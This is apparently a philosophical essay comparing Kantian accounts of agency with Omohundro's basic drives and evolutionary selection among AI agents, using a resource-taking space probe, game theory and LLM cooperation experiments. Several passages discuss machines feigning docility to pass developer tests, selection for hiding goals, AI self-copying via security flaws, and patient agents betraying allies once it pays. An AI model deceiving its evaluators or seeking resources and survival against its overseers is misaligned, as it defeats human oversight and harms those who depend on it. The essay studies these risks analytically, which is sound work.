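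In her own solution, Pauer-Studer distinguishes constitutive rules, which make a practice what it is, from regulative rules, which guide the people who take part in it. The same rule can do both. If you move a pawn sideways by mistake, your opponent will correct you and the game will go on. If you keep doing it, she will eventually conclude that you are no longer playing chess. Pauer-Studer applies this to the categorical imperative. A man who makes a lying promise to get a loan breaks a regulative rule, but he can still be a member of the moral community. Someone who rejects the idea of living with others under laws that all of them could accept may lose his identity as a moral agent. But on her view he is still an agent, because the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality and not of agency as such.

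This allows for the Mafioso and the probe, but Pauer-Studer must then explain why anyone should take part in morality. She answers that other people's actions affect us, and that without common rules each of us would be at the mercy of what others happened to want. She says this reason is more than instrumental, because common rules give us the status of beings whom others must respect. The reason applies more clearly to people who can hurt one another than to the probe, which the weaker inhabitants cannot use for their own purposes. She also accepts that an agent can reflect and still not commit itself to morality, and she thinks philosophers should not even try to show that the commitment is inevitable.

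### Room for violation

Korsgaard cannot avoid these problems by denying that agents ever violate the standards, because a principle that nobody could break would only describe what people do, as her example of the dentist showed. So a constitutive standard must allow for failure. But the more failure it allows, the less we can infer about how something behaves from the fact that it is an agent.

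Suppose a hundred machines visit the planet and ninety take the energy. Someone who calls a thing an agent only if it respects others would say that only ten agents came. She could say something similar whatever the numbers were, because she decides which machines are agents by looking at what they did. Korsgaard could say that all hundred were agents and ninety acted badly. Pauer-Studer could say that the ninety broke the rules of morality or had never accepted them. None of these descriptions would have helped the inhabitants predict how many machines would take the energy.

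Korsgaard's view does support one firm prediction, which is that every agent, however bad, should have some unity and take some means to its ends. This follows because a thing has to meet its constitutive standard to some extent. The prediction is very plausible, and a long competition would probably remove agents too scattered to finish anything. But the probe easily meets this minimum, and Omohundro also needs his agents to meet it, so Korsgaard's most reliable prediction is one he shares.

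Omohundro's claim has a similar weakness because he says drives will be present unless something counteracts them. If we assumed that something had counteracted the drive in every docile machine, his claim would fit any result. He can avoid this by saying what would counteract a drive, such as a restraint the designers built in, so that we can check for it before we see how the machine behaves. Kantians could do the same by saying which agents will comply with the moral law. Korsgaard's reply about the Mafioso suggests that these are agents who reflect on what they value, and Pauer-Studer's argument suggests that they are agents whom others can harm. A probe that never reflects on its goal and that the inhabitants cannot harm belongs to neither group.

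## How selection could produce or weaken the drives

Two probes might both guard their processors and collect energy from every star they pass, but for different reasons. The first has worked out that it needs energy to compute more digits of pi. The second comes from a long line of probes in which those that happened to collect energy left more copies. It inherited its desire for energy and may never have considered what the energy is for.

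The two probes would behave differently if energy stopped being useful. If the first probe's goal was a limited number of digits and it had them all, it could stop collecting energy. The second would continue, because energy has become a final goal for it.

People have many final goals of this kind. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to keep donating to sperm banks. Few men do this, because few people care about reproductive success as such. People want sex and want to raise children, and for most of human history those desires led to offspring without anybody planning it. People still have these desires, although contraception has weakened their connection to reproduction.

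Selection can also weaken a drive. A probe that took itself apart to build three new ones could leave more copies than a probe that preserved itself. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, mention social insects that die defending their hive and parents who risk their lives for their young.

### A difference of one percentage point

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) says he thinks natural selection will shape artificial agents too. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, later members must tend to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. When developers reuse the data or design of a successful AI system, they pass on some of its traits, so inheritance doesn't require copying a whole machine.

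None of these conditions requires reasoning. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner and have more cubs of his own, whether or not he understands this. Selection also worked without reasoning in Tierra, a digital world created by the ecologist Tom Ray, where small programs competed for memory and processing time and copied themselves with occasional errors. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how parasites emerged there that needed other programs to reproduce. Ray had not designed these parasites, and they could not reason about what they needed.

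A small difference in growth rate can eventually change the makeup of a population. Suppose 99 percent of probes belong to a restrained lineage that leaves inhabited planets alone and grows by 1 percent per period. The rest belong to an acquisitive lineage that takes whatever it can reach and grows by 2 percent. Both pass on their goals perfectly. Each period multiplies the ratio of acquisitive to restrained probes by 1.02/1.01, so *t* periods multiply it by (1.02/1.01)<sup>*t*</sup>.

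The change would be hard to notice at first, with the acquisitive share rising from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent in the first period and still below 3 percent after 100. The lineages are equal in size after about 466 periods. After 1,000 periods, the ratio of the acquisitive lineage to the restrained one has grown about 19,000-fold, and the restrained lineage makes up about 0.5 percent of the population.

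The restrained lineage has still grown to about 21,000 times its original size. According to Bostrom, a type of agent can be outcompeted either by losing its resources and dying out or by surviving as an ever smaller share of the whole. Only the second happens to the restrained probes as long as all lineages have room to grow. If there were room for only a million probes, the same shares would leave about 5,200 restrained ones, and their number would keep falling.

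The result also depends on reliable inheritance. If 1 percent of acquisitive probes became restrained per period and none changed the other way, the acquisitive lineage would grow by slightly less than 1 percent each period and never take over.

### Losing the goal along with the restraint

Bostrom worries that competition could remove much more than restraint. In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds into computers and start paying specialised programs to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their decision-making. More efficient rivals gradually displace those who prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but they do only dull, repetitive work.

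Bostrom calls the agents that lose out "eudaemonic", meaning conscious agents that still do things like art and friendship for their own sake. He doubts that play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, partly because advanced agents might reproduce without sex and could hire auditors to check one another's abilities directly. He offers both scenarios to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep leading somewhere good, not as predictions.

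Omohundro's drives are supposed to protect an agent's goal, but selection could strengthen the drive for resources while removing the goal it originally served. For example, a probe that spends energy calculating digits has less energy for copying itself, so probes that lose that goal could leave more copies.

### Wolves and dogs

Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to have this sort of effect on AI. He compares a system that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can and more, so its owner will tend to win. Similarly, a system that has become essential to a company's daily work is more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off. Neither system has to want power or survival for this to happen. Hendrycks also points out that AI generations could take minutes, so much selection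 could happen within a human lifetime.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dogs meet them just as wolves do. Dogs vary, their puppies resemble them, and some leave more puppies than others. But for many breeds, people chose meek and obedient dogs as parents. A dog that bit people was likely to be killed or kept from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of selection to show that AI systems undergo it, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

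Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to build, release and discard, and they have reasons to discard those that seem power-hungry. Competition need not remove those reasons. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, since it has far more uses and its designers understand it less well. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people breed some dogs to fight and armies may want lethal machines.

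A machine that understood how its developers were judging it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would pretend only if it were already selfish, so the pretending can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to a purely evolutionary argument, but the motive to pretend could come from the reasoning Omohundro describes, which their paper sets aside. Any machine with a goal it wants to keep has some reason to pass its developers' tests. If some machines hide their goals better than others, the developers will unintentionally select for that skill. Selection and reasoning could therefore reinforce each other in producing the drives, even while people control the machines' reproduction.

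### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They think AI development is getting closer to the second. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programs that rewrite their own code. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is breeding, because the programs reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

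Boudry also quotes several of their objections to the comparison with dogs. One is that farmers select animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry replies that decades of selection for better chess computers have not made them harder to control. But chess computers, like AlphaGo, have no information about anything beyond the board, so this is weak evidence about machines that can write software and use the internet.

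Another objection is that when anyone can download and alter a model, nobody is in charge of its evolution. Boudry points out that nobody was in charge of the evolution of dogs or medieval crops either. Thousands of breeders wanted different things, which made it less likely that all their animals would end up with the same bad trait. This is a good reply as long as people still choose which versions to copy.

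The dispute continued in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complicated systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, notes that dog breeders never knew what went on inside their dogs either. But a very capable machine could do far more damage in a single failure than a dog that bites someone once in ten thousand encounters.

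Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws in the host computer. Copying alone isn't enough for evolution, because selection requires variation among the copies. But the ability to copy means that one important barrier to an ecosystem scenario has already weakened. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable threshold for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

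Domesticated animals and plants have often escaped human control and reproduced on their own. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, domestication "is not always a one-way process". Both sides agree that if machines did the same, attempts to destroy them would spare those best at avoiding destruction, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses copy themselves without variation and none can make plans.

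### When every patient agent expands

Many final goals might survive even a long, unrestricted competition. Carl Shulman, a researcher, imagines two civilisations that start spreading through space at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast, because they can put off creating happy people until they have reached the farthest galaxies they can.

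The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Any such probe already needs a vast store of technical and astronomical data, and on Shulman's rough estimate the added instructions might slow it by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter more. With a growth disadvantage of one part in a trillion, the ratio in the earlier example would shift by about one part in a billion over 1,000 periods, rather than 19,000-fold.

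The competition ends because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe, even an advantage of a trillionth would eventually decide it. Shulman adds that computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes mutation much rarer than in animals.

The same argument applies to a probe that wants digits of pi and one that wants to count grains of sand. If both expand first and pursue their final goals later, selection favors neither. Instrumental convergence then preserves the variety of final goals, because agents with very different goals behave alike for as long as the competition lasts. Selection would still remove impatient agents, and Bostrom's eudaemonic agents are vulnerable partly because they want to enjoy their lives now.

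The argument has a weak point at the end of the race. When the probe starts computing pi, a neighbour that is still building weapons might attack it. The probe can defend itself and still compute digits if defence takes little energy, but if defence takes a lot, it may have to postpone computing pi for ever.

### The cost of respect

A final goal slows an agent's expansion if the agent has to serve it while expanding. Respect for others is such a goal, because it limits how an agent may expand. The probe can postpone computing pi, but it can't postpone respecting the inhabitants. If it takes the energy that heats their houses, it uses them merely as a means, even if it plans to compensate their descendants in a million years.

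How much respect costs depends on how much of the available energy belongs to somebody else. Suppose a lineage that takes everything grows by 2 percent per period, and that a lineage's growth is proportional to the energy it is willing to use. If 99 percent of probes are respectful at the start, 1,000 periods have these effects:

| Share of energy that respect rules out | Growth of the respectful lineage | Shift in the ratio | Respectful share at the end |
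|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.998% | 1.02-fold | 98.98% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 7-fold | 93% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 136-fold | 42% |
| 50% | 1% | 19,000-fold | 0.5% |

In a nearly empty galaxy, then, agents that respect what belongs to others give up so little energy that selection would hardly affect them. As the galaxy fills up, more of the energy belongs to someone, and respectful agents have to give up more. Shulman's argument therefore supports the survival of respect much less reliably than the survival of an interest in pi. But the calculation leaves out anything respectful agents gain by cooperating and anything acquisitive agents lose by fighting.

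### Stopping the process

Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent machines would submit to blind selection, since such machines could design their own successors. But machines that plan their successors would still compete with each other. One that designs its successors to compute pi may leave fewer of them than one that designs them to spread.

Perfect goal-content integrity would prevent new goals from appearing. Bostrom thinks advanced agents could make copying errors negligible, for instance by encrypting a machine's design so that almost any random change would wreck it. Learning and growth could still produce new motives, and he suspects that preventing this completely would require a society that let nobody experiment. Even exact copying would not stop selection between goals that the population already contains. In the growth example, both lineages passed on their goals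 perfectly, and the acquisitive one still took over. Goal-content integrity stops selection between goals only if all the agents start with the same goal, or with goals that make no difference to how fast they spread.

The other solution is a singleton, which has no significant rivals and can change which traits succeed. It could hold the two lineages' shares steady with a tax that cut the acquisitive lineage's growth from 2 percent to 1 percent. A smaller power could tax its own probes in the same way, but its untaxed neighbours would outgrow it and selection would continue between the powers. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton could control evolution, though a smaller power might also do so if defence were so much easier than attack that it could safely ignore its neighbours' growth.

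The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and that this control must be "absolute and complete". That would amount to a limited kind of singleton for AI, and it would need to come early. In the growth example, the restrained lineage would keep about 97 percent of the population if a singleton froze the shares after 100 periods, but little more than 1 percent if it froze them after 900.

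A singleton could be a government, but Bostrom's examples also include a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, and a widely shared, self-enforcing moral code. A code that required respect for others could preserve respect among agents that would otherwise be at a disadvantage for showing it. But a probe that had defeated all its rivals would also be a singleton. It could safely stop making copies and use all its energy, including any it took from the inhabitants, to compute digits of pi.

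## When selection favours conduct that resembles Kantian respect

Restraint slows a lineage's growth when much of the available energy belongs to others. A Kantian could reply that respectful agents have advantages that make up for this, so a long competition would favour them even if no singleton enforced respect. The best argument for this view combines selection with Korsgaard's account of agency:

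1. Selection favours effective agents.
2. To be effective, an agent has to be unified over time.
3. To be unified, it has to act on universal principles.
4. An agent that acts on universal principles has to respect others.
5. So selection favours agents that respect others.

### Effective at what?

Selection favours effective agents, but only those effective at surviving and leaving copies. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. All the agents ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, an agent with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them.

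When the market fined wrong answers, the agents' accuracy at arithmetic rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. When it instead charged agents for every token (a small chunk of text) they wrote, and not for mistakes, they became good at staying solvent, but their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. In populations without selection, accuracy drifted upwards, so the way the instructions changed between copies cannot explain the fall.

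An agent also needs some unity to survive and spread, but Bostrom's agents get it by protecting their final goals from change. The need for effectiveness and unity therefore supports the account of basic drives at least as well as it does Korsgaard's.

The probe already acts on a universal principle without respecting anyone. The weakest step in Korsgaard's argument was the one from universal principles to respect, and selection does not strengthen it. If two agents each have a reason to shoot the other, the one who shoots first may well leave more copies of itself.

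Conduct that looks like respect could still spread for a different reason. If agents often meet others of their own type, agents that act as they would want their type to act may do better than agents that don't.

### Homo moralis

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would survive if agents acted on their preferences but left copies according to the payoffs they received. Their answer is a type of agent they call homo moralis, whose utility is

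*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *k*)·*π*(*x*, *y*) + *k*·*π*(*x*, *x*)

Here *x* is the agent's own strategy, *y* is its partner's, and *π*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*. The agent gives weight *k* to *π*(*x*, *x*), the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, and weight 1 − *k* to *π*(*x*, *y*), its actual payoff. Alger and Weibull regard the hypothetical part as an application of Kant's categorical imperative, and they call *k* the degree of morality. An agent with *k* = 0 is purely selfish, while one with *k* = 1 does whatever would bring the highest payoff if everyone did the same.

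Their main result is that the stable value of *k* equals the degree of assortative matching, *a*. Suppose mutants with new preferences make up a tiny share of a large population. Then *a* is the probability that a mutant's partner is also a mutant. If pairs form at random, *a* is 0. For siblings who each take their preferences from one parent or the other, it is 1/2.

It can also be positive among unrelated people. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, business students graduate in classes of a hundred, and half of them later go into partnership with a classmate. If a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence forty students in one class, the chance that an influenced student's partner is also influenced is 1/2 × 39/99, or about 0.2.

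The payoff to a rare mutant explains why *k* should equal *a*. If the mutant plays *y* while everyone else plays *x*, it meets the ordinary type with probability 1 − *a* and its own type with probability *a*, so on average it earns (1 − *a*)·*π*(*y*, *x*) + *a*·*π*(*y*, *y*). This is the utility of homo moralis with *k* = *a*. If the ordinary agents have that degree of morality, they play the strategy that does best by this formula, and a mutant that behaves differently earns less. If their preferences lead them to play a different strategy, some mutant can usually earn more.

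The result depends on several assumptions. Agents cannot see each other's preferences or choose their partners, but they know how common each type is and respond as well as they can. Both partners face the same options, or at least have an equal chance of being in either position, and homo moralis must have a single best reply to its own strategy. The original model covers only pairs, but Alger and Weibull (2016) extend it to groups of any finite size. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) uses a group version in which the agent imagines that each of the others will independently switch to the agent's strategy with probability *k*.

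### Two probes at one star

Suppose two probes meet at a star, and each can either share the star's energy or try to grab it all. If both share, each gets 3. If one grabs while the other shares, the grabber gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both grab, they fight and get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each probe does better by grabbing whatever the other does, but both do better if they both share than if they both grab.

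For homo moralis, the same choices have these utilities:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3*k* |
| Defect | 5 − 4*k* | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*k*, which requires *k* to be at least 1/2. Cooperating with a defector is at least as good when 3*k* ≥ 1, which requires *k* to be at least 1/3. Oddly, it takes less morality to cooperate with a defector, because the agent gives up only 1 point by doing so, compared with 2 points when it cooperates with a cooperator.

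These thresholds assume that each probe must choose one act or the other. If probes can also randomise, Alger and Weibull's analysis implies that they always defect when *k* is below 1/4 and always cooperate when it is above 2/3. In between, they cooperate with probability (4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*). At the siblings' value of *k* = 1/2, this probability is 2/3.

A value of *k* = 1/2 is no longer enough for full cooperation. A probe that tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate earns 4 on average against a cooperator, and two such probes earn an average of 2.25 each. At *k* = 1/2, tossing a coin has a utility of 3.125, slightly more than the 3 from always cooperating.

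### Corrections to the theorem

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the theorem as Alger and Weibull stated it. In their example, a mutant that randomises between two levels of effort earns about 3.751, while the ordinary agents earn 3.75. They considered this a minor failure and repaired the theorem by restricting which mutants can appear.

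A more serious problem arises in games where partners do better by acting differently. Suppose two agents each choose how much effort to make, and only the larger effort benefits them. If *a* is 1/2, homo moralis with *k* = 1/2 earns about 4.33 among its own type. A mutant that tosses a coin to choose between an effort of 0.5 and one of 2.5 earns 4.75 and can invade. Homo moralis imagines its partner making the same effort it does, whereas two coin-tossing mutants often choose different efforts and so waste less.

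Akdeniz and colleagues show that ordinary altruists, who give some weight to their partner's payoff, can be more stable than homo moralis in such cases. In the dilemma at the star, the two types behave alike. An altruist that gives its partner's payoff a weight of *w* gets 3 + 3*w* from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from defecting, so it cooperates if *w* is at least 2/3. Against a defector it gets 5*w* from cooperating and 1 + *w* from defecting, so it cooperates if *w* is at least 1/4. Homo moralis has the same thresholds when agents can randomise, and between those thresholds the two types cooperate equally often. In this game, selection for cooperation would therefore not favour Kantian reasoning over simple concern for others.

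The theorem also takes the matching process as given. *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* (Newton 2014) shows that the main result fails if the tendency to meet one's own type can also evolve. Behaviour is then unstable if either an agent could gain by changing its own strategy or some other outcome would benefit one agent without harming another. In a single prisoner's dilemma this seems to leave nothing stable, since both players would do better under mutual cooperation than mutual defection, and in every other outcome somebody could gain by defecting.

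The evidence about people is mixed too. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that humans do not meet their genetic relatives unusually often compared with other animals, and that human morality extends to strangers. Humans are also better than other animals at working out what others want, while the theorem assumes that preferences are hidden. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), the formula cannot explain some regular experimental findings if the payoffs are only money. Alger and Weibull have identified one way selection could favour something like universalising, but it is unlikely to fully explain human morality.

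### One meeting or many

In *Playing Fair* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore objects to using Kantian reasoning to justify cooperation in a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once. On that reasoning, two rational players in the same position will think alike and therefore act alike, so either both will cooperate or both will defect, and each should cooperate. Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins. One player's choice does not cause the other's, and whatever the other does, a player who cares only about its own payoff gets more by defecting.

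Homo moralis does not commit this fallacy, since it need not believe that its partner will copy it. It cares about what would happen if its partner did. But then it is not really in a prisoner's dilemma. At *k* = 1, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1 whatever the partner does, so it has no temptation to defect. Binmore's objection still shows that a selfish agent has no reason to think this way in a single meeting, and Alger and Weibull's result does not give it one. Their result explains how agents with different preferences could spread when they often meet others of their own type, but if pairs form at random, selection favours the defectors.

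Even selfish agents can cooperate if they keep meeting. Suppose each probe follows a strategy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let *d* be the weight it gives to each round compared with the one before, which could be the probability that the two will meet again. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting now is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d* shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which means *d* is at least 1/2.

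This is the inequality for homo moralis facing a cooperator, with *d* in place of *k*. In both cases the agent weighs a payoff of 5 from exploiting its partner against a payoff of 1 when both defect. Homo moralis only imagines its partner defecting in return, while the selfish probe expects it to.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a general version of this result. If an outcome is better for every player than some stable outcome of the one-shot game, retaliation can sustain it when another round is likely enough. But everyone defecting in every round is also stable, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The players also must not know which round is the last, because they would then have no reason to cooperate in it.

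### Cooperation in populations of AI agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment on selection for cooperation among AI agents. Their agents could give up some of their own resources to benefit others. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Pilgrim and colleagues report that cooperation grew over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not grow reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in a certain direction whether or not those strategies scored well.

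In later experiments with newer models, the results depended heavily on how the agents met. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In one-shot games, nearly all the models defected. GPT-4o was the exception. It often cooperated, and its share shrank when the researchers simulated a population shifting towards higher-scoring models.

When the same partners played repeatedly, the simulated selection increased cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. When partners changed every round and the models could see one another's records, the average was 0.32 before selection, and it fell to 0.23 when they also saw the records of earlier partners.

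*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the dilemma at the star. Four models were each given three styles of prompt and wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for long repeated games. In simulated populations of twelve agents, copies of successful agents replaced other agents until only one attitude remained. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive agents won between 2 and 27 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

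The winning strategies cooperated selectively. Under the standard prompt, for example, the cooperative strategies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote cooperated with one another in almost every round but with aggressive opponents only 9 percent of the time. Retaliation also made cooperation fragile. When the simulation reversed a tenth of all moves at random, aggressive agents won more often in all twelve combinations. When the simulation also started with two-thirds of the agents aggressive, they won between 52 and 77 percent of the time.

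The results were much worse in large anonymous groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and who tended to copy others whose assistants earned more. The assistants could see how many others had cooperated, but not which ones. In groups of 64, between 9 and 19 percent of people ended up with a collective assistant, depending on the game. In groups of four, between 18 and 56 percent did.

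Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, who then do very well together. If so, chance produces a little of the assortment that Alger and Weibull's theorem requires. Another likely reason is that an agent in a group of 64 cannot punish one defector without hurting everyone else.

These experiments are better evidence about repeated play than about homo moralis, because the 2026 experiments did not vary how often agents met their own type. Researchers could test Alger and Weibull's prediction more directly by varying how often agents meet near-copies of themselves, without letting them recognise one another, and checking whether cooperation rises as such meetings become more frequent.

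### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, even a child who could easily be cheated. If he does this because a good reputation helps his business, his conduct conforms to duty, but he would be acting from duty only if he charged the fair price because it was right.

The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment resemble the shopkeeper who wants a good reputation. Their stated reasons for cooperating were mostly that it would earn them more points or that it was the best reply to the others' strategies. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) notes that selection through assortative matching can also favour cooperation among agents that do not consciously follow the Golden Rule.

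Parents' love for their children shows that a motive spread by selection need not be selfish. Selection might likewise produce agents that act from duty. Homo moralis comes closer to this than the shopkeeper does, because it cares directly about what would happen if its partner acted as it does.

Still, it differs from a Kantian agent. Unless *k* is 1, it will give up some morality for a large enough payoff. Even at *k* = 1, it chooses the strategy that would bring the highest payoff if everyone followed it, whereas Kant asks whether one could will one's principle as a law for everyone. Its formula includes no limit on what it may do based on a partner's freedom.

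An agent's motive matters most when its circumstances change. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Steven Byrnes observes that very few people cooperate sincerely for years and then turn on their allies as soon as they would benefit, partly because most people have social instincts and the rest tend to be impatient. A patient machine without such instincts might do this.

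### The probe among copies, strangers and equals

If the probe deals only with exact copies of itself, *a* is 1, and selection favours probes that cooperate fully with one another. Selection can even favour helping the weak. Alger and Weibull consider pairs in which chance makes one agent rich and the other poor, with equal odds for each, and in which extra wealth is worth less to the rich agent.

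Suppose one probe finds 9 units of energy and another finds 1, and that each probe's payoff is the square root of the energy it ends up with. With a degree of morality of 1/3 or less, the lucky probe gives nothing. At 1/2 it gives away 1 unit, and at 1 it gives away 4, which leaves each with 5. The poor probe's inability to retaliate doesn't change this result.

The planet's weaker inhabitants are in a different position because they are visibly not probes. Alger and Weibull predict that agents who can tell which group others belong to will have no morality towards other groups, even if they are moral within their own. The inhabitants will not carry a mutation that arises among probes, so a mutant probe that spares them never benefits its own type. In the business school example, graduates who could recognise their classmates would have a degree of morality of about 0.39 towards them and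 zero towards everyone else.

Letting agents choose their partners may not help outsiders either. In the model of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), stable outcomes always pair agents with others who carry the same visible label. Byrnes suggests that an AI that wants allies could copy itself. The probe could then have all the benefits of cooperation without dealing with the inhabitants. Repeated meetings would not protect the inhabitants, who cannot retaliate, and selection would favour probes that took their energy.

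In the variant, the inhabitants are as strong as the probe but still a different group, so Alger and Weibull's prediction is again zero morality. Their analysis of the hawk-dove game shows how this could affect a single meeting, in which two rivals want the same prize and each can fight for it or give way. If the harm from losing a fight is twice the value of the prize, agents with no morality choose to fight half the time, while agents with a degree of morality of 1/2 do so only one time in six.

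But the probe and its equals will meet again, so they can cooperate without morality. With the payoffs from the star, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation if the chance of another meeting is always at least 1/2 and neither side can destroy the other in a single attack. Each side may also be able to win the other's trust by changing its own goals, if the other can inspect them. In reply to Byrnes, Carl Shulman proposes that two AIs that cannot verify each other's goals could openly build a third machine to carry out their agreement, then take turns handing it small amounts of their resources.

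Any of these arrangements could keep the peace for a very long time, and an observer might find it hard to tell the probe's conduct from respect. If the inhabitants later grew weak, a probe that had cooperated only because they could retaliate would take their energy, but one that respected them or had truly made keeping the agreement a final goal would leave it alone.
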